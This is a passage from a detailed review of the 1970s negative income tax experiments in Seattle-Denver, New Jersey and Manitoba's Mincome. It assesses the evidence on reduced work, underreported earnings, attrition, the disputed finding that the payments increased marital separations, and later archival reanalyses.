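Burtless thought the three-year results understated the long-run effect of a modest NIT by no more than a third. Hall thought it was unclear whether they understated or overstated it, because people might work less during a temporary "sale on leisure" than they would under a permanent program. Burtless and David Greenberg did find that people on three-year plans, particularly women, reacted more strongly to the benefit-reduction rate than people on five-year plans. All of these comparisons include Seattle, so its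 problems with random assignment affect them too.

Plans that Congress might pass would also have different terms from the experimental ones. The average Seattle-Denver plan guaranteed 115% of the poverty line, more than Burtless thought any feasible reform could offer. To predict the effect of other plans, economists separated the change in hours worked into income and substitution effects. In Burtless's weighted averages, a 10% increase in income with no change in pay per hour reduces the hours of both husbands and wives by 1.1%. A 10% increase in take-home pay per hour, with income adjusted so that the worker is no better off, raises husbands' hours by 0.9% and wives' hours by 1.8%.

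In ordinary surveys, economists had found much stronger responses to pay than these, averaging 2.8% for men and about 20% for women. Hall convincingly argued that people who like to work tend to have higher wages, so economists who compare high-wage and low-wage workers in a survey mistake a difference in taste for a response to pay. In an experiment, workers with the same tastes have different take-home pay because of a lottery.

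Ashenfelter doubted that the two effects could be separated because simple comparisons between plans showed no clear pattern. One of Burtless's examples shows why. Among Seattle-Denver husbands on plans with a 50% rate, those with the lowest guarantee cut their earnings by $962 in the third year, while those with the highest cut theirs by only $592. But the designers had put mostly poorer men on the first plan and better-off men on the second. After Burtless adjusted both groups to the same mix of incomes, the low guarantee raised earnings by $753 and the high one lowered them by $1,994. The new order makes more sense, but both figures are far too imprecise for a government to use in setting a guarantee.

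The national simulations used these estimates anyway because there were no better ones. With a guarantee at the poverty line and a 50% rate, about 39% of couples would receive payments, and couples as a whole would work about 3.5% less. The plan would add $56 billion to $61 billion a year to welfare spending, in 1985 dollars. With a 70% rate, only about 15% of couples would receive payments. Recipients would cut their hours more sharply, but couples as a whole would work only 0.9% to 1.5% less, and the added cost would fall to between $15 billion and $26 billion.

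Two simulations of the same plans disagreed on whether single mothers would work more or less. One assumed that existing welfare was fairly generous, so it predicted that an NIT would cut many mothers' benefits and lead them to work more. Hall pointed out that better data on state welfare rules would therefore improve the forecasts as much as better data from the experiments.

### Did people work less, or report less?

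These estimates rely on what people told interviewers. Treated families had a reason to hide earnings, because each dollar they reported reduced their payment. Someone who omitted a job from the monthly income form would probably not mention it to the interviewer either. Control families had no such reason. If treated families hid some of their work, the estimates overstate how much less they worked because of the payments.

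Two teams, whose findings Burtless summarizes, checked the interviews against the earnings records that employers file for unemployment insurance. For Gary, Greenberg, Robert Moffitt and John Friedmann found in 1981 that using the records eliminated the entire fall in earnings and much of the fall in employment. For Seattle and Denver, Greenberg and Harlan Halsey found in 1983 that husbands and single mothers had misreported only a little, but that the fall in wives' earnings almost vanished in the records. An unpublished check against Social Security records also found more underreporting among wives than among husbands or single mothers, though the difference was smaller.

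This is the most serious challenge to the results for wives. It seems more likely that some treated wives kept working without reporting it than that they moved into jobs missing from employers' records. Those records leave out self-employment and informal work, but this would produce a false result only if the payments changed how many people held such jobs.

Burtless argued that it made little difference to taxpayers whether families earned less or hid earnings, because the program pays the same extra benefit either way. Ashenfelter replied that a real program would check incomes against government records, which would make earnings much harder to hide. Burtless answered that these records arrived up to 18 months late, too late to calculate a monthly payment. That delay reflected the technology of the time. A program with prompt payroll data could catch most hidden wages from formal jobs,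 but not from cash work.

Misreporting matters more for estimating how much families gained from the payments. A couple that actually lost $1,800 in earnings gained $900 from the experiment, while a couple that hid $1,800 gained $2,700. More underreporting therefore makes the experiments look better at reducing poverty but worse at checking incomes.

Hall asked why misreporting was rampant in some groups and almost absent in others with the same incentive, and nobody at the conference had an answer. He recommended that researchers estimate the response directly from employers' records, or use only the groups known to report honestly. Later analysts mostly did neither. Riddell and Riddell also use survey reports of hours and jobs, and their regressions do not correct for misreporting.

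### Missing families

New Jersey's main analysis included 693 couples. To qualify, a couple had to stay married for three years and answer both the survey before enrollment and the last quarterly interview. They could miss no more than five interviews in all, and no more than two in a row. The Seattle-Denver report similarly required families to stay in the data for the first three years.

Excluding families and quarters was normal practice at the time, but it makes the estimate less precise and could bias the results in either direction. With 693 families and only the middle eight quarters, the original New Jersey analysts had at most 5,544 quarterly observations on wives. Riddell and Riddell restored the excluded families and quarters, which gave them 13,309 observations.

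The change raised the estimated reduction in wives' work from 56 to 86 hours a year and made it highly significant. The estimate for husbands remained small and insignificant.

Putting families back does not recover data from people who stopped answering altogether. Ashenfelter and Mark Plant reported in 1990 that attrition in the combined Seattle-Denver data was not random. Riddell and Riddell tested for this by checking whether people who later dropped out had worked more or less than others before the payments began. Past work is a good guide to what the missing people would have done because, as Hausman and Wise found, people's earnings tend to persist over time.

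In Denver they found no difference, and they suspect the earlier finding came from Seattle. In New Jersey, men who later left had worked 33 fewer hours in the quarter before the experiment, about 7% of the average. In Winnipeg, men who left had been 4 percentage points less likely to have a job, a difference significant only at the 10% level.

Because this test combines the treatment and control groups, it would miss a pattern in which high earners left one group and low earners left the other, since the people who left would look average overall. A better test would compare the prior work of treated dropouts with that of control dropouts.

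### The 2025 estimates

Riddell and Riddell estimated how being offered an NIT affected couples in Denver, New Jersey and Winnipeg. They had set aside Gary and Seattle, and they did not analyze the rural experiment. The table shows their results, converted to annual hours.

| Site | Group | Average hours per year | Change in hours per year | Change in hours (%) | Change in share employed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
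| Denver | Women | 490 | −101 | −21% | −6.2 points |
| Winnipeg | Women | 542 | −144 | −26% | −7.0 points |
| New Jersey (all sites) | Women | 238 | −86 | −36% | −4.8 points |
| Denver | Men | 1,811 | −173 | −10% | −4.6 points |
| Winnipeg | Men | 1,478 | −123 | −8% | −4.6 points |
| New Jersey (all sites) | Men | 1,756 | −43 (not significant) | −2% | −0.7 points (not significant) |
| Scranton only | Men | 1,821 | −164 | −9% | −5.1 points |

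The paper gives a change of 35 hours a year for men in New Jersey, but its own estimate of 10.8 hours a quarter is about 43 hours a year. The other changes in hours are all significant at the 5% level.

New Jersey had the largest percentage reduction in women's work but the smallest reduction in hours. Only 15% of wives there had a job, compared with 41% of control wives in Winnipeg, so the average wife in New Jersey worked 238 hours a year. A cut of 86 hours was therefore a 36% reduction. Winnipeg's cut of 144 hours was only a 26% reduction, because women there worked more than twice as much to begin with.

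The percentages also use inconsistent baselines. Riddell and Riddell label the averages they divide by as control-group averages. The Winnipeg average does come from the control group during the experiment, but the Denver and New Jersey numbers match the averages for both groups before it. If women's hours were rising over time, the Denver and New Jersey percentages are too large. The baseline also explains why Denver's 21% is larger than the 14% that Burtless reported for wives on three-year plans in Seattle and Denver together. Both correspond to about 101 hours a year, but Burtless divided by roughly 710 hours instead of 490.

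The reanalysis hardly changed the estimated reductions in hours worked in Denver, which the original report had already put at 103 hours for women and 150 for men. In New Jersey, it strengthened a result for wives that was visible as early as 1971. It reversed the earlier finding only in Winnipeg, where the one previous estimate for couples had been close to zero.

Riddell and Riddell nevertheless say the standard account of the experiments is wrong, and they have a point. They quote a 2018 review by the economist Ioana Marinescu, which says the effect on employment was negative but "generally not statistically significant". An estimate can be insignificant because the effect is near zero or because the sample is too small to measure it, so this doesn't mean that nothing happened, though readers easily take it that way. The old New Jersey estimate for wives was a 25% reduction, based on a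 sample that had been cut in half.

They also emphasize how consistent the new results are across sites. The estimates for women are consistent, but imprecise. The 95% confidence intervals, which show the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data, are reductions of about 35 to 167 hours a year in Denver, 45 to 241 in Winnipeg and 38 to 135 in New Jersey. These ranges overlap a great deal, and all exclude zero. They are compatible with a true reduction of about 100 hours a year everywhere, or with one twice as large in one city as in another.

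Men in New Jersey are the exception. In Jersey City, Paterson and Passaic, they worked about 29 more hours a year, which is not significantly different from zero. Men in Scranton, Pennsylvania, worked 164 fewer hours, much like men in Denver. The gap between the New Jersey and Scranton results is about twice its standard error, so chance could explain it, but not easily.

This may also explain why the original analysis found that white husbands in the New Jersey experiment worked 5.6% less and Black husbands 2.3% more. Watts pointed out in 1971 that most of the white families lived in Scranton, Pennsylvania, and almost none of the other families did. The apparent racial difference could therefore have been a difference between Scranton and the New Jersey cities.

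There is only weak evidence that New Jersey's generous new welfare program explains the difference between the states. The program could have led control fathers to work less too, but Irwin Garfinkel concluded in 1977 that the experiment would have found much the same response without the program. Wives in the three New Jersey cities also reduced their hours by 44%, more than wives in Scranton, which is hard to explain if welfare was hiding the response.

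### Why the old Mincome estimate could not be reproduced

For three decades, the evidence on work from Mincome's randomized site came from Derek Hum and Wayne Simpson. In 1991 they estimated that men worked 17 fewer hours a year (1%) and women in two-parent families 15 fewer (3%). Neither reduction was statistically significant. Advocates of basic income have often quoted these numbers. Riddell and Riddell tried to reproduce them and failed, and neither the original data extract nor the code is available.

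The sample sizes Hum and Simpson reported do not match the public file for Winnipeg. They reported 302 treated couples and 348 controls, but the file has 325 treated couples, only 181 controls, and 195 couples who went through screening but never enrolled. The assignment model normally produced fewer controls than treated families, so a sample with more controls is suspicious. If someone had counted the 195 as controls, the control group would have had 376 couples, much closer to the reported 348.

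The file also contains an error that would make this mistake harmful. According to the documentation, a special code marks missing hours, but the file records them as zero, so couples who never took part appear not to have worked. Counting them as controls would lower the control group's average hours and hide a reduction in work among treated families.

This account plausibly explains the sample sizes, but it cannot fully explain the result. Suppose that 181 genuine control women worked an average of 542 hours a year and that 167 others, enough to reach 348, were recorded as working zero hours. The control average would fall to 282 hours. Treated women, at about 400 hours, would then appear to work well over 100 hours more than controls, rather than 15 hours less. The distortion would be even larger for men. Hum and Simpson may have included only some of these couples, or their statistical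 model may have removed part of the error, but nobody can tell without their data.

Their estimate for men was also flawed because it combined husbands with childless single men, a group that only Mincome enrolled and whose income bands had a different distribution. Riddell and Riddell added single men to the public data and still could not match the published figures.

Using only the public file, correctly coded, Riddell and Riddell find that women worked 145 fewer hours a year. This is almost the same reduction as in the full sample, which adds families from paper records in the archives, so the new result for women does not depend on those records. The result for men is less secure, because the reduction is about a third smaller in the public file and is statistically significant only when the extra families are included.

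### Would wives respond the same way today?

Married women had the largest percentage responses, at a time when many of them had no paid job. Far more married women work now, and they respond less to changes in pay and income than they used to. Riddell and Riddell cite Bradley Heim's 2007 study, which documented this drop in responsiveness in the United States between 1978 and 2002, and work by Benoit Dostie and Lene Kromann that suggests a similar drop in Canada.

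Applying the old percentages to modern families would therefore be a mistake. A wife who works 1,500 hours a year would cut her work by 540 hours if the New Jersey percentage applied to her, but by 86 hours, or about 6%, if the New Jersey reduction in hours applied instead. We can't tell from the experiment which is closer, because very few of the wives in it worked that much.

The response may not have disappeared. Dostie and Kromann found that married women who worked the fewest hours responded much more to wages than the rest. Couples with one main earner and a second who works a little are more likely to have incomes low enough to qualify for an NIT, so the families a program would reach may still behave somewhat like those in the 1970s. Cheaper child care could weaken the response by making it easier for mothers of young children to keep their jobs.

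The results for men may apply better today, since most men in the experiments already worked close to full time, as many low-income parents of both sexes do now. A reduction of 5% to 10% is a reasonable starting guess for couples in which both parents have steady jobs. But that range comes from Denver, Winnipeg and Scranton, and leaves out the New Jersey cities where men did not work less. Riddell and Riddell conclude that forecasting the response today would require new NIT experiments.

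## The finding that payments broke up marriages, and the dispute over it

Researchers designed the experiments to measure work, but the result that hurt the NIT most was about marriage. In 1977 the sociologists Michael Hannan, Nancy Tuma and Lyle Groeneveld reported that couples offered payments in Seattle and Denver separated much more often than control couples. Senators Daniel Patrick Moynihan and Russell Long cited the finding against welfare reform the next year. Economists had expected payments to keep couples together, yet for almost a decade nobody published a reanalysis that challenged the result. The economists Glen Cain and Douglas Wissoker then reanalyzed the same data and concluded that the payments had no effect of practical importance.

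### How payments could steady a marriage or end it

In Seattle and Denver in 1971, a mother of two with no earnings could get about $3,200 a year from AFDC, but usually only if the children's father was absent. If her husband earned $4,000, the family had that to live on while he stayed. If he left, she and the children had the $3,200 and he kept his wages, apart from any child support.

Under an NIT plan with a $3,800 guarantee and a 70% benefit-reduction rate, the couple would receive $1,000, bringing their total income to $5,000. If they separated, the plan would guarantee the mother $3,200, the same as AFDC. The plan would therefore add $1,000 to their income only if they stayed together. For this reason, Cain predicted in *The Income Maintenance Experiments the Issues of Marital Stability and Family Composition* that a plan no more generous than AFDC would reduce separations, though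 perhaps by very little.

A generous plan makes both choices more attractive. With a $5,600 guarantee and a 50% rate, the same couple receives $3,600 and has $7,600. But a mother who separates now gets $5,000 instead of $3,200. The extra money may ease the financial strain on the marriage, which researchers call the income effect. It also makes it easier for the wife to support herself and the children alone, which Hannan and his colleagues called the independence effect. Theory can't settle which is larger, though Cain expected the second to win. (The departing husband could claim too, but only if he earned less than about $2,000 a year, so Cain ignored his payments.)

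All of this assumes that couples respond to such incentives. Cain knew of no firm evidence that AFDC had broken up existing marriages. He thought it more likely that AFDC discouraged marriage among single mothers, who would lose their benefits if they married. Hoffman and Duncan later estimated, in *The Effect of Incomes, Wages, and AFDC Benefits on Marital Disruption* (1995), that AFDC income had a relatively small effect on the chance that a marriage would end, and that marriages in which the husband earned more were less likely to end. But those estimates come from surveys rather than experiments, and men who earn more may differ in other ways that help their marriages last.

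### What the original researchers found

Hannan, Tuma and Groeneveld followed 2,770 couples who lived together at enrollment, whether or not they were legally married. They counted a separation if it lasted at least 30 days and one partner stated that the couple had separated. Their model estimates the rate at which intact couples separate, so it can use couples who later dropped out of the study, up to the day they left. It has the form

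ln(separation rate) = a × (offered an NIT) + b × (traits of the couple)

Each coefficient is the natural log of the factor that multiplies the rate. For example, a coefficient of 0.45 for Black couples means the offer multiplied their separation rate by e^0.45, or 1.57.

The table shows the ratios for the first three years of the experiment. Cain and Wissoker take these ratios from the 1983 final report. A ratio of 1 means no effect.

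| Length of guarantee | White couples | Black couples | Hispanic couples |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Five years | 1.53 | 1.57 | 1.01 |
| Three years | 1.10 | 1.16 | 1.01 |

Only the five-year ratios for white and Black couples are statistically significant, and both are large. Among white control couples, 16% separated within three years, or about 5.6% a year. At 1.53 times that rate, or 8.6% a year, about 24% would separate within three years, which is eight more of every 100 couples. The control rates were already high (24% for Black couples and 20% for Hispanic couples), so the ratios are not large merely because few control couples separated.

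The final report put the increase in breakups at 40% to 60% for white and Black couples. It emphasized the five-year plans because they were closest to a permanent program. But only a quarter of the observations on couples offered payments came from white and Black couples on those plans. *A Reanalysis of Marital Stability in the Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment* (Cain and Wissoker, 1988) calculated that the original model gives an average increase of 20% across all ethnic groups and both program lengths.

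The estimates had also shrunk as more data came in. According to Cain, the 1977 article covered two years and reported that a $3,800 guarantee raised the yearly chance of separation by 63% for Black couples, 83% for Hispanic couples and 194% for white couples. A 1979 article covering three years reported increases of 57% to 129%. *The Effects of Negative Income Tax Programs on Marital Dissolution* (Groeneveld, Tuma and Hannan, 1980) no longer found an increase for Hispanic couples. Early estimates based on few separations are often too large, but the estimates would also shrink over time if the payments had led couples to separate sooner than they otherwise would have.

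The other US experiments gave little support for the finding. In the rural experiment, only about 2% of couples in either group separated. The Gary experiment showed no effect, but Hannan and his colleagues thought its data and administration were too flawed for it to count. The New Jersey results were inconclusive until Hannan's group reanalyzed them and found an increase in breakups, but the sample was much smaller than Seattle and Denver's and had lost more families. Because of problems with the marital status data, Riddell and Riddell did not try to check that result.

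### Why the least generous plans looked worst

The biggest surprise was that separations rose more under a $3,800 guarantee than under a $5,600 one. Among couples with five-year guarantees, the $3,800 guarantee raised the separation rate by 82% for white couples, 60% for Black couples and 30% for Hispanic couples. The $5,600 guarantee raised it by only 14% for white couples and 20% for Black couples, and lowered it by 34% for Hispanic couples. The $3,800 plans should have kept couples together, because they gave a separated mother with no earnings only what AFDC already offered her.

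Hannan and his colleagues suggested that a wife would value NIT money more than the same amount from welfare. AFDC carried a stigma, and she would have to apply at a welfare office and wait. Families in the experiment also knew what they would receive after a separation, while control families might not. The low guarantee could therefore make a wife more independent while adding too little to the couple's income to help the marriage. At higher guarantees, the extra income would help the marriage enough to offset the effect of her independence.

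Cain thought that information and ease of claiming could affect when couples separated, but not whether they did. A wife determined to leave would soon find out about AFDC, and would be unlikely to stay married for years to avoid applying. Stigma could have a lasting effect, but Cain doubted that it was strong, because many families already on AFDC refused to switch to NIT plans that paid more. However, those families were afraid of losing Medicaid or housing subsidies, so their refusal is weak evidence about stigma.

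Chance may explain some of the pattern. Of the 1,481 couples on payment plans, about 490 had a $3,800 guarantee. If ethnic groups and program lengths were spread evenly across the plans, only about 70 of those 490 were white couples with five-year guarantees. The 82% increase would then amount to about 20 separations instead of 11 or 12. The Conlisk-Watts model may also have contributed, since it assigned mostly poorer couples to the low guarantees. If those couples were more likely to separate in response to payments, the assignment would have exaggerated the low guarantees' effect on separations.

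When the critics Cain and Wissoker (1988) reanalyzed the data in *Marital Breakups in the Seattle-Denver Income Maintenance Experiment*, they also found that couples were less likely to separate if the wife would receive more after leaving. They called this surprising and acknowledged that it remained a challenge for an economic explanation.

### Cain and Wissoker's reanalysis

Cain and Wissoker began by rerunning the original analysis and got the same average increase of 20% in marital breakups. They then kept the original method, which they praised as pioneering, but changed which couples and years it covered and what it assumed. Their result differs because of those choices, and a reader can accept some and reject others. Popular accounts of basic income are therefore wrong when they say, as they sometimes do, that researchers later discovered a statistical error and that the effect on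 divorce vanished once they fixed it.

Cain and Wissoker first removed couples without children, about 10% of the sample, because neither AFDC nor a likely national NIT would cover them. They then separated the NIT from the job training and counseling program that ran alongside it. Among couples with children, 473 were offered only the NIT, 870 were offered both, 544 were offered only training, and 547 were controls. The original model used a single NIT effect for the first two groups, plus separate terms for training. But training could itself strain a marriage by making a wife less dependent on her husband's wages, and about as many wives as husbands took part. Cain and Wissoker therefore treated the 473 couples offered only the NIT as the proper test of an NIT.

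They also used all the data, which ran for up to five years for most families and seven for a few, and gave full weight to the three-year plans, which about 69% of the couples on the experimental programs had. They combined the three-year and five-year control groups because the two formed a random sample only when taken together. Staff had chosen the five-year controls some months into the experiment, from families that had not yet dropped out, so only 9.5% of them left within five years, compared with 24% of the three-year controls within three.

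With these changes, the separation rate was 14% higher for couples on the NIT than for controls (13% in a slightly different version of the model). About 5.7% of NIT couples separated each year, compared with 5% of controls. If those rates lasted ten years, 444 of every 1,000 NIT couples would separate, compared with 401 of every 1,000 control couples.

The 14% difference is not statistically significant, but that is weak evidence that the payments had no effect. About 550 couples with children separated during the experiment. If the NIT-only and control groups had proportionate shares of these, a rough 95% confidence interval runs from 12% fewer separations to 48% more. Cain and Wissoker made the test cleaner but much less precise by restricting it to the NIT-only group.

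Their remaining adjustments brought the estimate closer to zero. One concerned timing. If a couple planned to separate in the fourth year, a three-year plan gave them a reason to do it in the third, while the wife could still draw the payments. A new program may also cause an early burst of separations among unhappy couples who could not previously afford to part. In both cases a short study would overstate the effect. Cain and Wissoker found that the separation rate fell by 14% a year among NIT couples and by only 3% among controls. Their model implies that 17% more NIT couples than controls would have separated after three years, but only 5% more after five years and 3% fewer after seven.

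This pattern is plausible, and it fits the way the published estimates shrank. But the differences in trend between the groups were significant only at the 13% level, and few couples were in the experiment long enough to show what happened later, with only about 30% taking part for five years and 6% for seven. Fragile marriages also tend to end first in any group, which makes the separation rate fall over time even if nobody changes their plans. Cain and Wissoker tried to allow for this but could not get stable results.

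The next problem was that more control couples dropped out of the study, about 20% compared with 12% in the NIT groups. A wife on the NIT usually received much more money after a separation, so she had a strong reason to stay in the study. A control wife had no such reason, and separation can lead people to stop answering surveys. The study would therefore record nearly all the separations in the NIT group and miss some among the controls.

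Nobody knows how many separations went unrecorded, so Cain and Wissoker assumed that control couples who dropped out separated 25% more often than control couples who stayed, and that NIT couples who dropped out separated half as often as NIT couples who stayed. These assumptions lowered the increase from 14% to about 5%, before any adjustment for timing. The direction of the correction is convincing, but its size depends on the assumptions. If NIT couples who dropped out separated as often as those who stayed, the increase would still be around 10%.

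Finally, they took account of couples who got back together. Of 624 wives who separated and stayed in the study, 184 later reconciled with their husbands and 83 remarried. Separated wives on the NIT reconciled at a rate about 20% to 27% higher than separated wives in the control group did. Some of these separations may have been trivial. NIT families reported their household members every month, and their payments usually rose if the husband left, while control families reported only once every four months. A control couple could part for six weeks and reunite without anyone recording it. There was also some fraud, though neither side thought it was common enough to matter much.

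### The case for the original finding

Hannan and Tuma defended their conclusion in 1990, when the *American Journal of Sociology* published Cain and Wissoker's paper. The final report already contained much of the case for their conclusion, and Cain and Wissoker's own figures also support it.

Most of the couples on payments were also offered training, and their separation rate was 38% higher than the controls'. Training alone raised the rate by 12% and the NIT alone by 14%, which would give about 28% if the effects simply multiplied. The observed 38% is higher, but not by enough to show that the combination works differently from its parts. If training has about the same effect with or without an NIT, it makes sense to use all 1,343 couples on payments, as the original analysis did, instead of discarding two-thirds of them. Cain and Wissoker estimated that the 38% would shrink to 16% after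 five years, or 6% with the correction for attrition, but those estimates rely on the same uncertain time trends.

The original researchers had looked for those trends and found no significant change over time in the effect of the payments. They had also tested how attrition would affect the results if couples who dropped out separated two to ten times as often as those who stayed. They judged that a reasonable correction would lower the ratios by about 10% for Black couples and 5% for white couples. The five-year ratios would then be about 1.41 and 1.45, which are still large increases, so attrition alone can't explain the main result.

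They also had a reason to prefer the five-year plans. A wife might be more willing to leave her husband if the payments were permanent than if they would stop within three years, so a three-year plan would understate the effect of a national program. Cain and Wissoker answered that, once they allowed for time trends, couples on five-year plans separated slightly less than those on three-year plans. However, couples switched to a twenty-year plan separated much more often than the controls. The difference was not statistically significant, with 93 couples in one group and 87 in the other, and the staff had formed both groups after the original random assignment. The result still counts somewhat against the view that long guarantees do no harm.

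The economist Michael Keeley supported the original finding using a different method in *The Effects of Experimental Negative Income Tax Programs on Marital Dissolution* (1987), which started from a model of how a household uses its time and money. In models of this kind, couples gain from marriage partly because one partner can specialize in paid work and the other in work at home. An NIT adds unearned income, which Keeley's model predicts will reduce separations, and cuts take-home pay per hour, which it predicts will increase them. Riddell and Riddell report that when Keeley tested the model on the Seattle and Denver data, he found a sizable increase in separations among couples offered payments.

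Keeley's theory could also explain, without appealing to stigma, why the least generous plans appeared to increase separations most. A low guarantee with a high benefit-reduction rate adds little to a couple's income but takes most of each extra dollar they earn. A high guarantee adds much more income for the same loss of take-home pay. If both of Keeley's predictions are right, low guarantees should increase separations most, as Hannan and his colleagues found. But Keeley studied the same experiment, so his result is not independent confirmation. Any problem with the Seattle and Denver samples would affect all three analyses.

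### Seattle and Denver separately

All the early studies of marriage combined the data from Seattle and Denver. Riddell and Riddell analyzed each city separately in 2025 because random assignment appeared to have failed in Seattle. They counted a couple as having split up if the partners lived apart at any point during the experiment, even if they later reunited. They also analyzed 821 couples in Winnipeg.

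| Site | Control couples who separated | Change for couples offered an NIT | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seattle | 21.2% | +6.8 points | +1.7 to +11.9 |
| Denver | 27.4% | +1.5 points | −3.4 to +6.4 |
| Seattle and Denver together | 24.4% | +3.8 points | +0.3 to +7.3 |
| Winnipeg | 24.6% | −1.6 points | −6.7 to +3.5 |

The combined increase for Seattle and Denver is 16% of the control rate, close to Cain and Wissoker's 14% and not far from the 20% average in the original model. The analysts have therefore always largely agreed on the average difference in the raw comparison, but they dispute whether the NIT caused it and whether it would last.

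Riddell and Riddell say the finding comes solely from Seattle, and they make a good case against the Seattle result. Treated men there already earned much less than control men, and poorer couples tend to separate more often, so some of the gap would probably have appeared without any payments. The original analysis did adjust for estimated normal income and past welfare receipt, though, which should have removed part of this bias. Seattle's control group also seems unusual in the table. Treated couples separated at almost the same rate in both cities, about 28% in Seattle and 29% in Denver, and the cities differ mainly because so few of Seattle's control couples separated.

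The Seattle estimate is 5.3 points higher than the Denver estimate, but the standard error of that difference is about 3.6 points, so the difference could easily be due to chance. The Denver interval includes the 3.8-point increase for the two cities together. Taken alone, the Denver results are consistent with either no effect or the average effect in the original study.

The two cities also differed in ethnic makeup. All the Hispanic couples lived in Denver, where they made up roughly a third of the sample, and the original researchers had found no effect for Hispanic couples. Including them would pull Denver's average toward zero even if payments affected white and Black couples equally in both cities. This is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because if payments had no effect on Hispanic couples, an effect of only about 2 points on Denver's other couples would produce the average of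 1.5. Separate estimates for each ethnic group in Denver would show how much of the gap it explains, but Riddell and Riddell report only the average. They also don't list the training program among their controls, so Cain and Wissoker's objection to mixing it with the NIT still applies.

Winnipeg is more useful because it had a separate sample and passed the balance tests. Treated couples there separated slightly less often than controls and reported happier marriages. Averaging Denver and Winnipeg, with more weight on the more precise estimate, gives an effect of almost exactly zero and a 95% interval of about 3.5 points in each direction. An overall increase of 40% to 60% would have added at least 8 points, so the combined estimate rules it out. It doesn't rule out a 10% increase, or a larger one confined to particular couples or plans.

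### Whether more separations would be a harm

Even a perfect estimate for existing couples would leave out much of what an NIT might do to families, including any new marriages it encouraged. Under AFDC, an unmarried mother usually lost her benefits if she married the father of her children, while an NIT would let her keep some. Suppose that a new NIT leads 40 such mothers to marry and that 15 of them later separate. There would be 15 more separations, but 25 more mothers would be living with the father, and the other 15 families would have had two parents for a time. Cain used a similar argument to show that separations and family stability can rise together.

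The experiments could not measure these new marriages properly because they included too few single people and some of the incentives were unrealistic. In Seattle and Denver, a young adult from a treated family who married or moved in with someone could bring that partner into the program, even if the couple had no children. A national program would probably not allow this. Cain concluded that a proper experiment on family decisions would need to run for a long time and include people who had not yet married, and that it would probably cost too much.

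Taxpayers usually pay more when a couple separates. In the earlier example of a husband earning $4,000, the $3,800 plan pays the couple $1,000 but pays the mother $3,200 once he leaves. This raises the program's cost but does not necessarily harm the economy, since both parents may work as much as before.

It is harder to say whether the adults are worse off. Cain applied the usual economic assumption that people who are given more options and choose to change how they live are better off for it. This is most persuasive for a wife who had stayed in a bad marriage only because she could not afford to leave, and less so when one partner leaves against the other's wishes, because only one of them made the choice.

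Children have no say in whether their parents separate, and Cain and Wissoker thought that most people regard separation as bad for children in poor families. They did not test whether it was, but they estimated how much time couples spent together, which may matter more to a child than whether the parents ever separated. After counting reconciliations, they found that couples offered only the NIT spent slightly more of their time together than control couples, although the difference was too small to be meaningful.

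## What archives and earnings records revealed decades later

The original researchers concentrated on the harm an NIT might do by reducing work or breaking up marriages. They paid little attention to whether families were happier or healthier, and none of them followed participants beyond the 1970s. Three later projects studied some of what they had left out, using paper questionnaires from Winnipeg, hospital records from Dauphin, and Social Security records for families from Seattle and Denver.

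### How Mincome ended and what stayed on paper

Mincome had a fixed dollar budget at a time of high inflation, so its money bought less each year. By the time payments stopped in 1978, Manitoba had elected a new government, and both it and the federal government had other priorities. They closed the project without paying for any analysis, and nobody wrote a final report. The survey and payment records, still mostly on paper, went to the national archives.

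In 1981 the federal government paid to restore some of the data, and by 1983 researchers could get a computer file covering part of the Winnipeg site. Few used it, because interest in a guaranteed income had faded. The file of survey answers collected after enrollment covered only households whose adult heads had stayed the same throughout. It also left out most of a questionnaire about marriage and about 260 Winnipeg families that staff had recruited a year late, when they feared too few people would take part. Much of a separate file of non-economic answers is useless because nobody wrote a codebook for it.

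Riddell and Riddell discovered how much was missing when they failed to reproduce the published estimates for single mothers. In April 2023 they began checking the public file against the paper records, family by family. They found paper records for 913 of the 921 enrolled households of all types listed in the file. They also found 146 of the 147 households that had answered the first survey but were missing from the later file.

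The old Mincome study of work reported more control couples than the file contains. Lost records for hundreds of control families are an unlikely explanation, because the archive stores its boxes by family number, not by treatment group.

The recovered records added 95 couples from the original sample and 220 from the late one to the 506 already in the file, bringing the total to 821. The paper reports an increase of about 65%, but its counts give 62%.

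### Happiness and marriage in Winnipeg

Mincome staff asked husbands and wives about their marriages at enrollment and again about two years later. They asked about general happiness three times during the payments. The table compares the answers of people offered payments with those of the control group.

| Answer | Control women | Effect on women | Control men | Effect on men |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
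| Happy in general | 84.7% | +4.6 points | 80.0% | +5.2 points |
| Happy with the marriage | 75.4% | +12.4 points | 85.3% | +6.6 points (10% level only) |
| Satisfied with spouse's help at home | 57.4% | +15.5 points | 83.4% | +6.7 points (10% level only) |
| Agrees with spouse about housework | 44.3% | +12.1 points | 51.4% | +4.1 points (not significant) |

All the results for women, and the result for men's general happiness, are significant at the 5% level. Women offered payments also went to worship services about 20% more often, while men's attendance did not change.

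About 87% of control wives were happy with their marriages at enrollment, but only 75% were two years later. Among wives offered payments, the share stayed at roughly 88% or 89%. Since the two groups started out similar, the later difference probably comes from the payments or from who kept answering. Among those who answered, the payments seem to have prevented a decline. This could be a real benefit, since inflation was high and control families had less money to cope with it. But the same pattern would appear if the happier control wives had stopped answering.

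Only 496 of the 821 wives (60%) answered the later question about their marriage. If the response rate was the same in both groups, the missing treated wives would have to be about 19 percentage points less likely to be happy than the missing control wives for the overall difference to be zero. That gap is large but possible. Riddell and Riddell found that people who later left the study had been about as happy with their marriages at enrollment as those who stayed, but this test combines the treatment and control groups, as does their attrition test for work.

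Families may also have given positive answers out of gratitude, since the project interviewing them was paying them. Gratitude alone would probably have raised all the answers by similar amounts, and it does not easily explain why only women went to worship services more often. However, most husbands were already satisfied with their wives' help, so their answers had less room to improve.

The paper describes these results as an increase in household production, meaning unpaid work such as cooking and child care. That would fit the finding that both spouses did less paid work. But the questions measured people's satisfaction with their spouse's help, not hours of housework. A wife might be more satisfied because her husband did more, or because the couple had fewer money worries and argued less.

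Riddell and Riddell also suggest that happier marriages could last longer. Couples who were happy with their marriage at enrollment were 7.2 percentage points less likely to separate during the experiment, and couples who agreed about housework were 7.4 points less likely. If both links were causal, the improvements among wives would reduce separations by about 1.8 points. The estimated reduction in Winnipeg was 1.6 points, but this estimate was too imprecise to confirm the idea. Unhappy couples may also separate for reasons that more money would not fix.

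### Hospital stays in Dauphin

In Dauphin, every low-income family could enroll in Mincome, because the planners wanted to see how a guaranteed income would work across a whole community. They did not set out to study health there, but Manitoba's public health insurance program kept records of residents' hospital stays and doctor visits. Decades later, the economist Evelyn Forget used these records to look for an effect on health, and published the results in *The Town with No Poverty* (2011).

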